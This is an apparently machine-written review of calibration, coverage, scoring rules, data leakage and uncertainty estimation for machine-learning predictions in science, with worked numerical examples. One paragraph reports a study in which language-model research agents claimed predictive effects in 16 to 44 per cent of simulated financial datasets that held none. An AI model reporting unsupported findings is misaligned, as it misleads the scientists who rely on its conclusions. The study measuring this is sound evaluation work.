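# Calibration, Uncertainty Estimates and Formal Guarantees in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery

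## How machine-learning outputs become scientific conclusions

Scientists now use machine-learning models to predict many quantities that they once had to measure or calculate, such as the shape of a protein or the energy of a crystal. A prediction becomes part of a scientific conclusion when someone publishes it or uses it to choose an experiment, and from then on its likely error matters as much as its value. A model is calibrated if its stated uncertainty matches its observed error. For example, if it assigns a probability of 80 per cent to each of a thousand predictions, about 800 of them should be correct. A formal guarantee is a theorem that bounds how often a procedure errs under stated assumptions, and a method can have such a guarantee without being calibrated, or be calibrated without having one.

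In *How AI is Changing the Practice of Science* (2025), the University of Cambridge's AI programme, ai@cam, reported from a workshop that researchers need confidence intervals on their models' outputs and that larger models do not make these easier to get. The kind of interval or probability a scientist needs depends on how they use the output.

### Five uses and the error that matters in each

A biologist who wants the structure of one protein can look up a prediction by AlphaFold, DeepMind's structure-prediction system, instead of growing crystals. According to Sarti and Cazals (2026), in *Fold or flop*, the AlphaFold database holds more than 200 million structures. Each residue (one amino acid in the chain) has a confidence score called pLDDT, usually from 0 to 100, which estimates the structure's local accuracy. The biologist needs the prediction to be right for this protein, at the site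 being studied. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, compared predictions with structures from crystallography. For residues that scored above 90, the median error was 0.6 ångströms, less than half the length of a carbon–carbon bond, but 10 per cent of them were off by more than 2 ångströms. Proteins shift a little between crystal forms, which accounts for some of the error, but crystal structures of the same protein in different forms differed by a median of only 0.3 ångströms.

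Some systematic mistakes also receive high scores. Sarti and Cazals describe physically implausible helices, 100 to 300 residues long, that frequently score above 70. A score for one quantity also need not apply to another. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) reports that pLDDT does not indicate how well AlphaFold 3 predicts the structural change that a mutation causes, since predictions of that change were no better for structures with scores of 90 or more.

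A materials scientist may have a million hypothetical crystals but money to make only a hundred, so they use a model to shortlist the candidates. Drug companies rank molecules for testing in much the same way. One bad entry on a shortlist matters little, but each one wastes a test, so a list full of them is a serious problem. A crystal counts as stable if no combination of competing known compounds has a lower energy, and researchers usually shortlist every crystal that a model predicts to meet this criterion. *CrystalJev* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) checked this practice for 65 models against density-functional theory, the quantum-mechanical calculation that serves as the gold standard. Depending on the model, between 24 and 93 per cent of the shortlisted crystals were stable.

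Confidence scores can also mislead protein designers. *Confident and Wrong* (LoPrete and Jeremić, 2026) reports tests of proteins designed to bind the metal terbium. Of 90 designs that had passed a filter on structural confidence, 15 bound it, compared with 80 of 96 designs from a model trained on binding measurements. LoPrete and Jeremić work for the company that built the second model, which was trained on about 2,500 in-house measurements, many of them on close relatives of the test protein. The size of the gap is therefore weak evidence about structural methods in general, but 75 designs still passed the confidence filter and failed to bind. *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality* (Sagadinov, Viliuga and Elofsson, 2026) examines a related problem with ipTM, AlphaFold's score for how well it has placed two proteins relative to each other. The score lies between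 0 and 1, but people who read it as a probability overestimate how many of their selected structures are good, especially when "good" means very accurate.

Some conclusions concern a whole population rather than any single item, such as whether chemical modifications of proteins occur more often in disordered regions, the stretches that have no fixed structure. Laboratory measurements of disorder are expensive, so researchers have used AlphaFold's predictions instead. When Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) treated those predictions as measurements in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, the resulting interval was far too narrow and significantly overestimated the link between modification and disorder. The question remains a standard test case, and *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) uses a version of it for phosphorylation, a common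 modification.

The main concern in a population estimate is bias, which more data does not remove. Suppose that 20 per cent of residues have some feature, and that a model detects 95 per cent of these but also flags 10 per cent of the others. The model classifies 91 per cent of residues correctly, but it flags 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 27 per cent of them. With a million predictions, the usual formula gives a 95 per cent interval from 26.9 to 27.1 per cent, which is far from the true value of 20 per cent.

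Physicists and astronomers often want to infer a parameter they cannot observe directly, such as the density of matter in the universe. The standard method requires the likelihood, which is the probability of the data for each possible value of the parameter. They cannot compute this for complicated systems, but they can write a simulator that produces artificial data for any value they choose. *Coverage is not enough* (2026) describes simulation-based inference, in which a neural network trains on many simulated pairs of parameters and data to approximate the quantities that researchers cannot compute. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) tests such methods on problems from particle physics, astronomy, epidemiology and population dynamics.

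The main risk in this use is that the range of plausible values excludes the true one. The true values behind real observations are unknown, so researchers check the method on simulated ones. *Simulation-based inference for gravitational-wave cosmology* (2026) tests its network on 10,000 simulated spectra whose true parameters are known, and counts how often the network's region contains them. If its 90 per cent regions contain the true parameters less than 90 per cent of the time, the network is overconfident. The Dark Energy Survey, which maps how matter bends the light of distant galaxies, ran a similar test on its inferred parameters, and *Dark Energy Survey Year 3 results* (2026) calls the results excellent.

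In the newest use, an AI research agent receives a dataset and itself judges whether an effect exists. The agent is a language model that writes and runs its own analyses. The damaging error is to report an effect that does not exist. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, gave four agents simulated financial returns and asked for a model that would forecast them better than their historical average. Of the datasets, 110 contained no real effect. The agents reported success in 16 per cent (GPT-6.1 Sol) to 44 per cent (GPT-6.1 Terra) of these, while a conventional statistical test, corrected for the number of predictors it tried, did so in 8 per cent. Liu did not tell the agents how much evidence to require, so these rates reflect the standards the agents chose. Agents that analyse biological or physical data must also choose how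 much evidence to require.

### Coverage and the two kinds of interval

Coverage is the share of cases in which an interval or set contains the true value. Marginal coverage averages over all cases. If a method covers the truth for 95 per cent of well-folded proteins and 45 per cent of disordered ones, and nine proteins in ten are well folded, its marginal coverage is 90 per cent, which overstates its reliability for disordered proteins. Conditional coverage holds for each input or group, and is much harder to achieve.

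Two kinds of interval share the name "error bar". Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, separate them by what each treats as random. For a confidence interval the parameter θ is fixed and the dataset D is random. An interval from θ₋(D) to θ₊(D) has confidence level 1 − δ if, for every possible θ,

$$P_{D \sim p(\cdot|\theta)}\big(\theta \in [\theta_-(D), \theta_+(D)]\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

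If 25 independent measurements from a normal distribution with a known standard deviation of 2 have an average of 10, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true mean θ is 10 ± 1.96 × 2/√25, or about 9.2 to 10.8. Over many repetitions of the experiment, 95 per cent of the intervals calculated this way would contain θ, but this particular interval either contains it or does not.

A credible interval treats the data as fixed and θ as random, in the sense that a probability distribution expresses what the scientist knows about θ. The scientist starts with a prior distribution and updates it on the data by Bayes' rule to get the posterior, p(θ|D). A 1 − δ credible interval contains at least 1 − δ of the posterior probability. Suppose an experiment succeeds in 3 of 10 trials and θ is the long-run success rate. With a flat prior, the central 95 per cent credible interval runs from 0.11 to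 0.61. With a prior that mildly favours values near one half (a Beta(2,2) distribution), it runs from 0.14 to 0.61. As data accumulate, the prior's influence fades and, if the model is right, credible and confidence intervals come to agree. With little data, a 95 per cent credible interval may contain the true value less than 95 per cent of the time for some values of θ. The coverage tests in cosmology check a weaker property, coverage on average over parameters drawn from the prior.

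### Exchangeability and the two kinds of uncertainty

Most guarantees for machine-learning predictions use a calibration set, which is labelled data held out from training and used to set or correct the uncertainty estimates. These guarantees extend to new cases if the calibration data and the new cases are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, although the cards are not independent. If a model's errors on 19 calibration items and one new item are exchangeable, each of the twenty has the same chance of being the largest, so the new error exceeds all the others at most one time in twenty. Conformal prediction uses this fact to build prediction sets from past errors. The assumption fails when the new items come from a different population, for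 example when the calibration crystals are familiar oxides and the candidates are not.

Uncertainty also differs in whether more work can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, and epistemic uncertainty from limited knowledge that more data could improve. For a prediction y from input x, with model parameters θ learned from data D, the total variance splits into the two:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y|x,D) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta|D}\big[\mathrm{Var}(y|x,\theta)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_{\theta|D}\big(\mathbb{E}[y|x,\theta]\big).$$

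The first term is aleatoric and the second epistemic. If two equally plausible models predict 2 and 4, and each assumes noise with variance 1, the aleatoric and epistemic parts are each 1 and the total is 2. Learning which model is right would remove the epistemic half. The split partly depends on the model. Haußmann and colleagues give the example of a die roll, which is random only to someone who does not track the die's motion, whereas radioactive decay is random in standard quantum mechanics no matter what one tracks.

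### P-values and false discoveries

When scientists test whether an effect exists, the null hypothesis is that it does not. A p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of getting data at least as extreme as those observed. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. A test at the 5 per cent level rejects the null hypothesis when p is 0.05 or less. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a false positive.

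A single test at the 5 per cent level gives a false positive at most one time in twenty when the null hypothesis is true, but false positives accumulate over many tests. A laboratory that tests 2,000 true null hypotheses at this level should expect about 100 false positives. If it also tests 200 real effects and detects 80 per cent of them, it reports 160 true findings and about 100 false ones. About 38 per cent of its discoveries are then wrong, even though each test kept its false-positive rate at 5 per cent.

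The false discovery rate measures this directly. With V false findings among R reported, it is

$$\mathrm{FDR} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{V}{\max(R,1)}\right],$$

where the maximum only prevents division by zero when there are no findings. It suits shortlists well, because it is the expected share of wasted tests. The alternative is to make even one false positive unlikely, for instance by testing each of the 2,000 hypotheses at 0.05/2,000 = 0.000025, but so strict a threshold also discards many real effects.

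An agent that tries several analyses and reports the best one is more likely to report a false positive, as a laboratory is on a larger scale. In Liu's experiment, each dataset came with eight candidate predictors. When there is no real effect, eight independent tests at the 5 per cent level produce at least one false positive 34 per cent of the time. In Liu's simulations without any signal, the best of the eight predictors was a false positive 39 per cent of the time before correction, about as often as some of the agents were fooled.

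### The parts of a guarantee

Every guarantee has three parts: the quantity that it covers, the assumptions under which it holds, and the population or repetitions over which its error rate averages. The confidence interval for the 25 measurements covers the mean θ, assumes independent normal noise of known size, and averages over repetitions of the experiment. Change any one of these and the 95 per cent no longer applies. The five uses need different guarantees:

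| Use | Quantity covered | Typical assumptions | What the error rate averages over |
|---|---|---|---|
| One item | The true value for a new item | The new item is exchangeable with the calibration set | Calibration sets and new items |
| Shortlist | The share of false leads on the list | The candidates are exchangeable with the calibration set | Repeated screens |
| Population estimate | A mean, rate or odds ratio | The gold-standard labels come from a random sample of the population | Repeated samples |
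| Physical parameter | The value behind the observation | The simulator and the prior are right | Parameters from the prior, with simulated data for each |
| Agent's verdict | Whether an effect exists | The test accounts for every analysis the agent tried | Repeated datasets without an effect |

A false discovery rate of 10 per cent is an average over screens, so a single shortlist may contain 25 per cent false leads without violating the guarantee.

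### Theorems or tests

Researchers disagree over whether a scientific conclusion needs a formal guarantee or whether it is enough for the method to have proved reliable in tests. One argument for guarantees is that they can hold regardless of how the model works internally. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct intervals for population quantities without assumptions about the predictor, so a poor predictor makes the intervals wider but not invalid. Deep ensembles train several copies of a network and use their disagreement as the measure of uncertainty. They have no comparable guarantee and, as Haußmann and colleagues point out, rely more heavily on empirical checks.

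One objection to formal guarantees is that their assumptions tend to fail when scientists search for something new. Materials researchers deliberately look for candidates unlike the ones they already have labels for, and Kang and colleagues found that their guarantees held only when the calibration data came from the same pool as the candidates. A scientist who has fresh labels from that pool can count how often the intervals contain the true value instead of relying on a guarantee.

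If 95 out of 100 intervals contain the truth, the real coverage could still be anywhere from about 89 to 98 per cent, and the result carries over to the next case only if that case resembles the hundred tested. A coverage test on simulated data also cannot reveal that the simulator misrepresents nature. *On the Need to Align Intent and Implementation in Uncertainty Quantification* (Trivedi and Nord, 2025) argues that an uncertainty estimate must match its target, and calls for both theorems and tests. The hard cases are methods that have passed every test anyone has run but have no theorem behind them, and theorems that depend on an assumption nobody can check.

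## Forms of calibration and how they are measured

A calibration test compares a model's predicted uncertainty with the observed outcomes over many cases, so its result depends on which cases it pools. A model can match the observed frequencies across a whole library of molecules and still be miscalibrated within every chemical family in it. Stronger forms of calibration prevent this by requiring agreement within smaller groups of cases.

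### Four forms of calibration

The most common form concerns a yes-or-no outcome Y, such as whether a molecule binds its target (Y = 1 if it does). If p(X) is the probability that the model gives to candidate X, probability calibration requires

$$P(Y=1 \mid p(X)=p) = p$$

for every value p that the model uses, however little the candidates that receive it have in common.

For a numerical outcome, such as an energy, a model can state quantiles. Its τ-quantile, q_τ(X), is the value that Y should fall below with probability τ. Quantile calibration requires

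$$P\big(Y \le q_\tau(X)\big) = \tau \quad \text{for every } \tau \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

If a model's quantiles are calibrated, the interval from the 5 per cent quantile to the 95 per cent quantile contains the truth 90 per cent of the time. Coverage concerns a single level, as Haußmann and colleagues point out, so a model can have correct 90 per cent intervals and 50 per cent intervals that are far too narrow. When errors should follow a normal distribution, physicists check all levels together by dividing each error by its stated standard deviation. These ratios, called pulls, should have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If their standard deviation is 1.5, nominal 95 per cent intervals contain the truth only about 81 per cent of the time.

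Probability and quantile calibration apply to different kinds of output, and both average over the whole population. Calibration within groups is stronger, because it requires the same agreement inside each group G on a chosen list, such as a list of protein families:

$$P(Y=1 \mid p(X)=p,\ X \in G) = p.$$

Multicalibration requires a predictor to be calibrated within each of many overlapping groups. According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026), learning such a predictor with a calibration error of ε takes roughly ε⁻³ labelled examples, compared with ε⁻² for ordinary calibration. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, an error of 0.05 takes about 8,000 labels instead of 400.

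The strongest form, full conditional calibration, requires P(Y=1 | X=x) = p(x) for every candidate x. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser, 2025) explains that no experiment can confirm this, because it concerns the long-run frequency at each x and a test set is finite. (Conditional coverage, the equivalent for intervals, also cannot be guaranteed without strong assumptions.) The paper adds that matching frequencies is a poor goal where data are scarce. After one successful trial, the unbiased estimate of the success rate is 1, with a variance of zero. A flat prior gives 2/3, which is biased but much more sensible.

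### What a calibrated model can miss

Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 candidates a 0.7 probability of success. Half belong to group A, where 90 per cent succeed, and half to group B, where 50 per cent do. In total 450 + 250 = 700 succeed, so the model is perfectly calibrated overall, but its probability is 0.2 too low for group A and 0.2 too high for group B. The model gives a chemist who can test only 100 candidates no reason to prefer any of them, so the chemist should expect 70 successes. If the model instead gave each candidate its group's success rate, the chemist would choose from group A and expect 90.

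Scoring rules register this difference. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome,

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2,$$

and lower is better. The model that always gives 0.7 scores 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. A model that gives 0.9 in group A and 0.5 in group B scores 0.09 and 0.25 in the two groups, which averages 0.17.

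The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. If the true success rate is q and the forecast is p, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

which is smallest when p = q. The mean absolute difference is not proper. If q is 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected absolute error of 0.42, while a forecast of 1 has 0.30, so this rule rewards exaggeration.

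Averaging the same identity over all candidates splits the Brier score in two. Let C be the true success rate among candidates that received the same probability p. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{BS}] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(p-C)^2\big]}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[C(1-C)\big]}_{\text{refinement}}.$$

*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun et al., 2026) gives the general version, which holds for every proper score. Anyone with enough labels can remove the calibration term by replacing each stated probability with the success rate observed for it. The refinement term falls only if the model gets better at separating good candidates from bad ones. For calibrated models, this ability corresponds to sharpness, which is how close the stated probabilities are to 0 or 1. The table adds a third model, which separates the groups but states probabilities that are too extreme.

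| Probabilities for groups A and B | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score | Forecast successes in best 100 | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 70 | 70 |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 90 | 90 |
| 0.99 and 0.95 | 0.105 | 0.17 | 0.275 | 99 | 90 |

The third model puts the candidates in the same order as the second, so it is just as good for choosing which to test. It is unreliable for deciding how many to test, because it forecasts 970 successes among the 1,000 candidates and only 700 occur. The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Both models have an AUROC of 0.74 because it depends only on the order.

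AlphaFold's ipTM score has a high AUROC but is misleading when read as a probability. Sagadinov and colleagues recalibrated it with isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing curve from scores to success rates. They fitted a separate curve for each definition of a "good" structure. The resulting probabilities were close to the observed share of good structures, even among the few structures with the highest scores.

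Log-loss, another proper score, is −ln p when the event happens and −ln(1 − p) when it does not. The two calibrated models in the table have log-losses of 0.61 and 0.51. Log-loss penalizes confident mistakes much more than the Brier score does. If a candidate with a predicted success probability of 0.9999 fails, the Brier score is close to its maximum of 1, while log-loss is 9.2 and has no upper limit.

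For numerical outcomes the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the whole forecast distribution F with the observed value y:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\big)^2\,dz.$$

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) integrates the Brier score for the question "is the value at most z?" over all thresholds z, and lower scores are better. If the mean of a normal forecast is 1 unit from the true value, the forecast scores 0.60 with a stated standard deviation of 1, 0.94 with 0.1, and 2.38 with 10. The score therefore penalises error bars that are too narrow as well as those that are too wide.

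As *Calibrated Uncertainty for Molecular Property Prediction using Ensembles of Message Passing* (2021) points out, a model can do well on the usual calibration measures for numerical predictions by using its average error as the error bar for every molecule. A chemist cannot tell from such error bars which predictions to trust, so it is also useful to check how much the error bars vary between molecules. Ordering checks test whether larger error bars go with larger errors. They do not test whether the error bars are the right size, a weakness described in *Evaluating Scalable Uncertainty Estimation Methods for DNN-Based Molecular Property Prediction* (2019), so a model whose error bars are all half the right size would pass.

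### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A reliability diagram sorts predictions into bins by stated probability and plots the observed success rate in each bin against the average stated probability. A calibrated model's points lie near the diagonal, while an overconfident model's points form an S-shaped pattern. *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in PROTAC Activity Prediction* (2026) gives a typical example of overconfidence for PROTACs, drug molecules that make a cell destroy a chosen protein. In the lowest bin, the model's average probability was 0.054, but 29 per cent of the molecules were active. In the highest bin, the average was 0.941, but only 65 per cent were active.

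Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. With n_m of the N predictions in bin m, an average stated probability p̄_m and an observed success rate ȳ_m,

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\bar{y}_m - \bar{p}_m\big|.$$

For the third model in the table it is 0.27, the average of 0.09 and 0.45.

Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how the predictions are binned. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.65 to half its candidates and 0.75 to the other half, but the true rates are 0.75 and 0.65. A single bin from 0.6 to 0.8 gives an ECE of zero because the errors cancel, while two bins give the correct value, 0.10. Narrow bins contain few cases, so the observed rate in each differs more from the true rate by chance. For a perfectly calibrated model whose 1,000 predictions all lie very close to 0.7, the expected ECE is about 0.01 with one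 bin, 0.04 with ten equally filled bins and 0.11 with a hundred. Published ECEs are therefore hard to compare unless the bins and the number of test cases are the same.

*On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (Kängsepp et al., 2025) traces the problem to overfitting. The bin averages amount to a correction curve fitted to the test data, and ECE measures how far the predictions are from that curve on the same data. The paper proposes choosing the number of bins by cross-validation.

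Berta and colleagues estimate calibration error without bins, by measuring how much a model's score improves when its probabilities are corrected. For the third model, replacing 0.99 with 0.9 and 0.95 with 0.5 would lower the Brier score by 0.105, which is exactly its calibration term. They fit such a correction on part of the test data and measure the improvement on the rest. An imperfect correction captures only part of the possible improvement, so the estimate is too low on average. To test the method, they took 176 real yes-or-no classifiers and simulated the labels, so that they knew the true errors. Most estimators that fit and measure on the same data overestimated the average absolute error in 69 to 98 per cent of trials, compared with 13 to 34 per cent for variants of the new method. In the median case, the new estimator recovered 84 per cent of the true absolute error but only 37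 per cent of the squared error. Many of these classifiers were already well calibrated, which makes their errors hard to measure by any method.

### How much data a calibration test needs

An estimate of calibration error that tends to be too low can show that a model is miscalibrated, but without further assumptions no estimate can certify that a model is calibrated. Suppose a model gives every candidate a slightly different probability near 0.7, and the true success rate is 0.9 for a randomly chosen half of these probabilities and 0.5 for the rest. Each probability occurs only once, with a single success or failure, and about 70 per cent of the outcomes are successes, just as they would be if the model were calibrated.

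Areces, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Two fundamental limits for uncertainty quantification in predictive inference*, turned this into a bound. Suppose that a model uses at least d different probabilities between ε and 1 − ε, and that a test on n labels must tell a calibrated model from one with calibration error δ. In the worst case, the test's false-alarm rate and miss rate add up to at least

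$$1 - \frac{n\delta^2}{2\sqrt{d}\,\epsilon(1-\epsilon)}.$$

A test needs at least 1,350 labels to detect a calibration error of 0.05 if the model outputs 100 different probabilities between 0.25 and 0.75, and at least 13,500 if it outputs 10,000. These figures assume that the test's false-positive and false-negative rates sum to 0.1. If the model can output any number in that range, no amount of data is enough.

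Calibration error can be bounded by making an assumption about how the true success rate varies with the stated probability. In *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2025) give an upper bound that holds if the true rate does not swing up and down too much, which is plausible when higher scores mean better candidates. Where that assumption can't be defended, they add a small random perturbation to the model's outputs, which forces the true rate to vary smoothly. On three classification tasks, a perturbation of about 0.016 hardly changed the AUROC, but certifying the error to within about 0.02 took around ten million labels. In their simulations, ordinary ECE did very well on three of four artificial models, but on the fourth its error stayed large however much data they added.

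Comparing the calibration of two models also requires many labelled test items. *The Verification Tax* (2026) puts the smallest difference in calibration error that n test items can detect at about (Lε/n)^{1/3}, where ε is here the share of wrong predictions and L limits how fast the gap between stated and true probability can change. With L = 1 and 10 per cent wrong predictions, detecting a difference of about 0.05 takes 1,000 items, and detecting a difference of 0.01 takes 100,000. Few laboratories have that many gold-standard labels. A few hundred are enough to detect severe miscalibration, but not to confirm that a model is calibrated to within a percentage point.

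### Data leakage

All these estimates assume that no information from the test set reached the model during training. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* describes violations of this assumption, known as data leakage, and *Characterizing Uncertainty in Machine Learning for Chemistry* calls them rather common in chemical data. Leakage often occurs through near-copies. If one of two almost identical molecules is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the model can reproduce a memorized answer. Its confident predictions on the test set are then correct and the reliability diagram looks excellent, but on new molecules the model remains confident and is right less often.

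Leakage can also spoil recalibration. Papamentzelopoulos and Nikoletseas (2026), in *Trustworthy Stress Detection from Wearable Sensor Signals for Preventive Anxiety Monitoring*, studied models that detect stress from heart rate and skin conductance, using data in which consecutive rows from one person overlap by more than 99 per cent. They recalibrated with temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a number T, so that a T above 1 makes its probabilities less extreme. When the calibration set shared people with the training set, one model looked so accurate that the best T was 0.05, the lowest value they allowed. When the calibration set contained only people absent from training, the best T was 6.0. In a two-class problem, a T of 0.05 would turn a probability of 0.8 into near certainty, and a T of 6.0 would turn it into 0.56. For another model, a standard method based on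 decision trees, the ECE was 25.6 per cent after conventional recalibration and 5.4 per cent after recalibration on people absent from training.

The remedy is to split the data by whatever makes cases similar, such as the person, the target protein or the molecular scaffold (a molecule's core ring structure). In the PROTAC study, no target protein in the calibration set appeared in the training or test data, and recalibration still cut the ECE from 0.150 to 0.031. *Data splitting to avoid information leakage with DataSAIL* presents software that searches for such splits in biological data.

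The size of the effect varies. *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (2026) found that prediction sets covered 64.8 per cent of the rarer class of molecules under random splits and 61.3 per cent when test molecules had new scaffolds, a small difference compared with how far both fell short of the target. Random splits can also leak information across time, because they let a model train on data from the same days it is tested on. In a test on advertising clicks, *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) measured ECEs under random splits that were 55 to 74 per cent of those on the following day's data. With a later starting date, this held only for the simplest of the three models.

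### Second-order calibration

The model that gives all 1,000 candidates 0.7 would pass even a leak-free test with unlimited data, because probability calibration does not depend on whether the 0.7 averages over two groups with different success rates. Many models also output a variance σ², such as the disagreement within an ensemble, as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues, 2026) shows how to test this variance. A model is second-order calibrated if, among all candidates that receive the same mean m and variance σ², the true success rates average m and have variance σ².

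In the example, the true rates are 0.9 and 0.5, which have a variance of 0.04. A model that outputs 0.7 with σ² = 0.04 for every candidate is therefore second-order calibrated, although it cannot tell which group a candidate belongs to. The total variance of an outcome, 0.21, splits into 0.17 of aleatoric and 0.04 of epistemic uncertainty. These numbers match the Brier scores, and learning the groups would improve the model's score by 0.04.

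To measure the error, let η₁ be the average true rate among candidates with the same output and η₂ the average squared true rate. Then

$$\mathrm{CE}_2 = \mathbb{E}\,\big|\eta_1 - m\big| + \mathbb{E}\,\big|\eta_2 - (m^2+\sigma^2)\big|.$$

If the model outputs 0.7 with σ² = 0, the first term is zero and the second is |0.53 − 0.49| = 0.04. Two independent trials of each candidate can reveal this error, but one label per candidate cannot, because 70 per cent succeed whether or not the groups exist. Both trials succeed for 53 per cent of candidates if the groups exist, and for 49 per cent if every candidate has a true rate of 0.7.

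The method therefore needs pairs of labels, which a laboratory can get by repeating a noisy assay. Repeating a deterministic calculation, such as the calculation of a crystal's energy, gives the same answer each time, so all the uncertainty is epistemic.

Ciosek and colleagues again perturb the model's outputs slightly. For a fixed amount of perturbation, their estimate's error shrinks as 1/√n, apart from logarithmic factors, and they prove that no method can improve on the 1/√n rate. The same technique gives this rate for ordinary calibration error, an improvement on the n^(−1/3) rate of the 2025 method. The result applies only to the perturbed model, so scientists who rely on it must use the perturbed outputs. A smaller perturbation requires more data.

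The estimated η₁ and η₂ also provide a correction, which replaces m with η₁ and σ² with η₂ − η₁². In a test on simulated data with an ensemble of 20 deliberately undertrained networks, the ensemble's uncorrected variance had a correlation of only 0.10 with the true variance. A correction fitted on 20,000 pairs of labels raised the correlation to 0.74 and cut the second-order error from 0.37 to 0.04.

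They also used real votes on the sentiment of weather-related messages, where the task was to find items on which two people would disagree. The corrected model found 46 disagreements per 100 items checked, compared with 31 for the best method that corrected only the mean and 50 for an ideal one. They had constructed the model's scores so that neither number alone could identify these items, so the gain on an ordinary model may be smaller.

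## Uncertainty estimates that models produce themselves

Gaussian processes, networks that output a variance, deep ensembles and approximate Bayesian networks can all estimate their own uncertainty without a calibration set. They derive their error bars from the training data and from assumptions built into the model. It is convenient to have an error bar for every prediction, but any mistake in the assumptions carries over into the error bars.

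### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process treats the unknown function as random and assumes that its values at nearby inputs are correlated. The kernel, k(x, x′), gives the covariance between the values at two inputs and usually falls smoothly as they move apart. Training sets only a few numbers: the distance over which the correlation fades, the overall variance and the noise in the measurements. Most software picks the values that make the training data most probable. For a new input x\*, it then computes a mean and a variance:

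$$\mu_* = k_*^\top (K + s^2 I)^{-1} y, \qquad \sigma_*^2 = k(x_*,x_*) - k_*^\top (K + s^2 I)^{-1} k_*.$$

Here y holds the measured values, K holds the covariances between all pairs of training inputs, k\* holds the covariances between x\* and each training input, and s² is the noise variance.

Suppose a Gaussian process with kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/2) is fitted to a single measurement of 2, taken at x = 0 with noise variance 0.1. It predicts 1.8 ± 0.3 at x = 0, 1.1 ± 0.8 at x = 1 and 0.0 ± 1.0 at x = 3, where the measurement has almost no influence. The error bars widen away from the data, as scientists want. If the kernel and the noise level are right, 95 per cent intervals contain the true value 95 per cent of the time, on average over the functions that the kernel describes. A kernel that assumes too smooth a function gives intervals that are too narrow. The method is also limited to fairly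 small datasets because it requires a matrix inversion, which takes about a thousand times as much computation for ten times as many measurements.

### Variance outputs, ensembles and Bayesian networks

A neural network can have two outputs, a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). Training minimizes the average over the training data of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln \sigma^2(x) + \frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)}.$$

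Among similar inputs, this loss is lowest when σ² equals the average squared error. If the predicted mean is off by 1, −2 and 2 on three similar training cases, the best variance is (1 + 4 + 4)/3 = 3. The network learns how large its errors were on the training data, whether they came from noise or from a poor fit. At prediction time, one pass through the network gives both the mean and the variance. The variance is too small if the network has memorized its training data, because its errors on that data are smaller than its errors on new cases. The loss does not constrain the variance far from the training data.

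A deep ensemble consists of M such networks, trained on the same data from different random starting weights. At prediction time, each member outputs its own mean μₘ and variance σₘ². The ensemble's prediction is the average mean μ̄, with variance

$$\sigma^2 = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2}_{\text{average predicted noise}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{disagreement}}.$$

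An ensemble's variance splits into aleatoric and epistemic parts, with the members standing in for the plausible models. If five members predict 2.0, 2.2, 1.9, 2.1 and 1.8, each with a noise variance of 0.04, the aleatoric variance is 0.04 and the epistemic variance, which is the variance of the five predictions, is 0.02. The total variance is 0.06, so the prediction is 2.0 ± 0.24 (one standard deviation). For a yes-or-no outcome, each member outputs a probability, and the ensemble outputs the average and standard deviation of these probabilities.

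A Bayesian network starts with a prior distribution over its weights and updates it on the training data. Its prediction is an average over all weight settings, weighted by their posterior probability. Computing this average exactly is infeasible for a large network, so approximate methods sample a limited number of weight settings and apply the same two formulas to them. Monte Carlo dropout does this with little computation by switching off a random set of the network's units on each pass, in training and at prediction time, and comparing the results of many passes.

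Grefsrud and colleagues treat a deep ensemble as another approximation of this kind. Trivedi and Nord object that physicists often report an ensemble's variance as uncertainty even though it has neither calibrated coverage nor the meaning of a Bayesian posterior.

### Why a model can be confident and wrong

If the five ensemble members in the example were trained on measurements from an instrument that reads 1 unit too low, the true value is about 3, four standard deviations from the prediction. Training a hundred more members on the same data would not help, because they would all learn the same offset.

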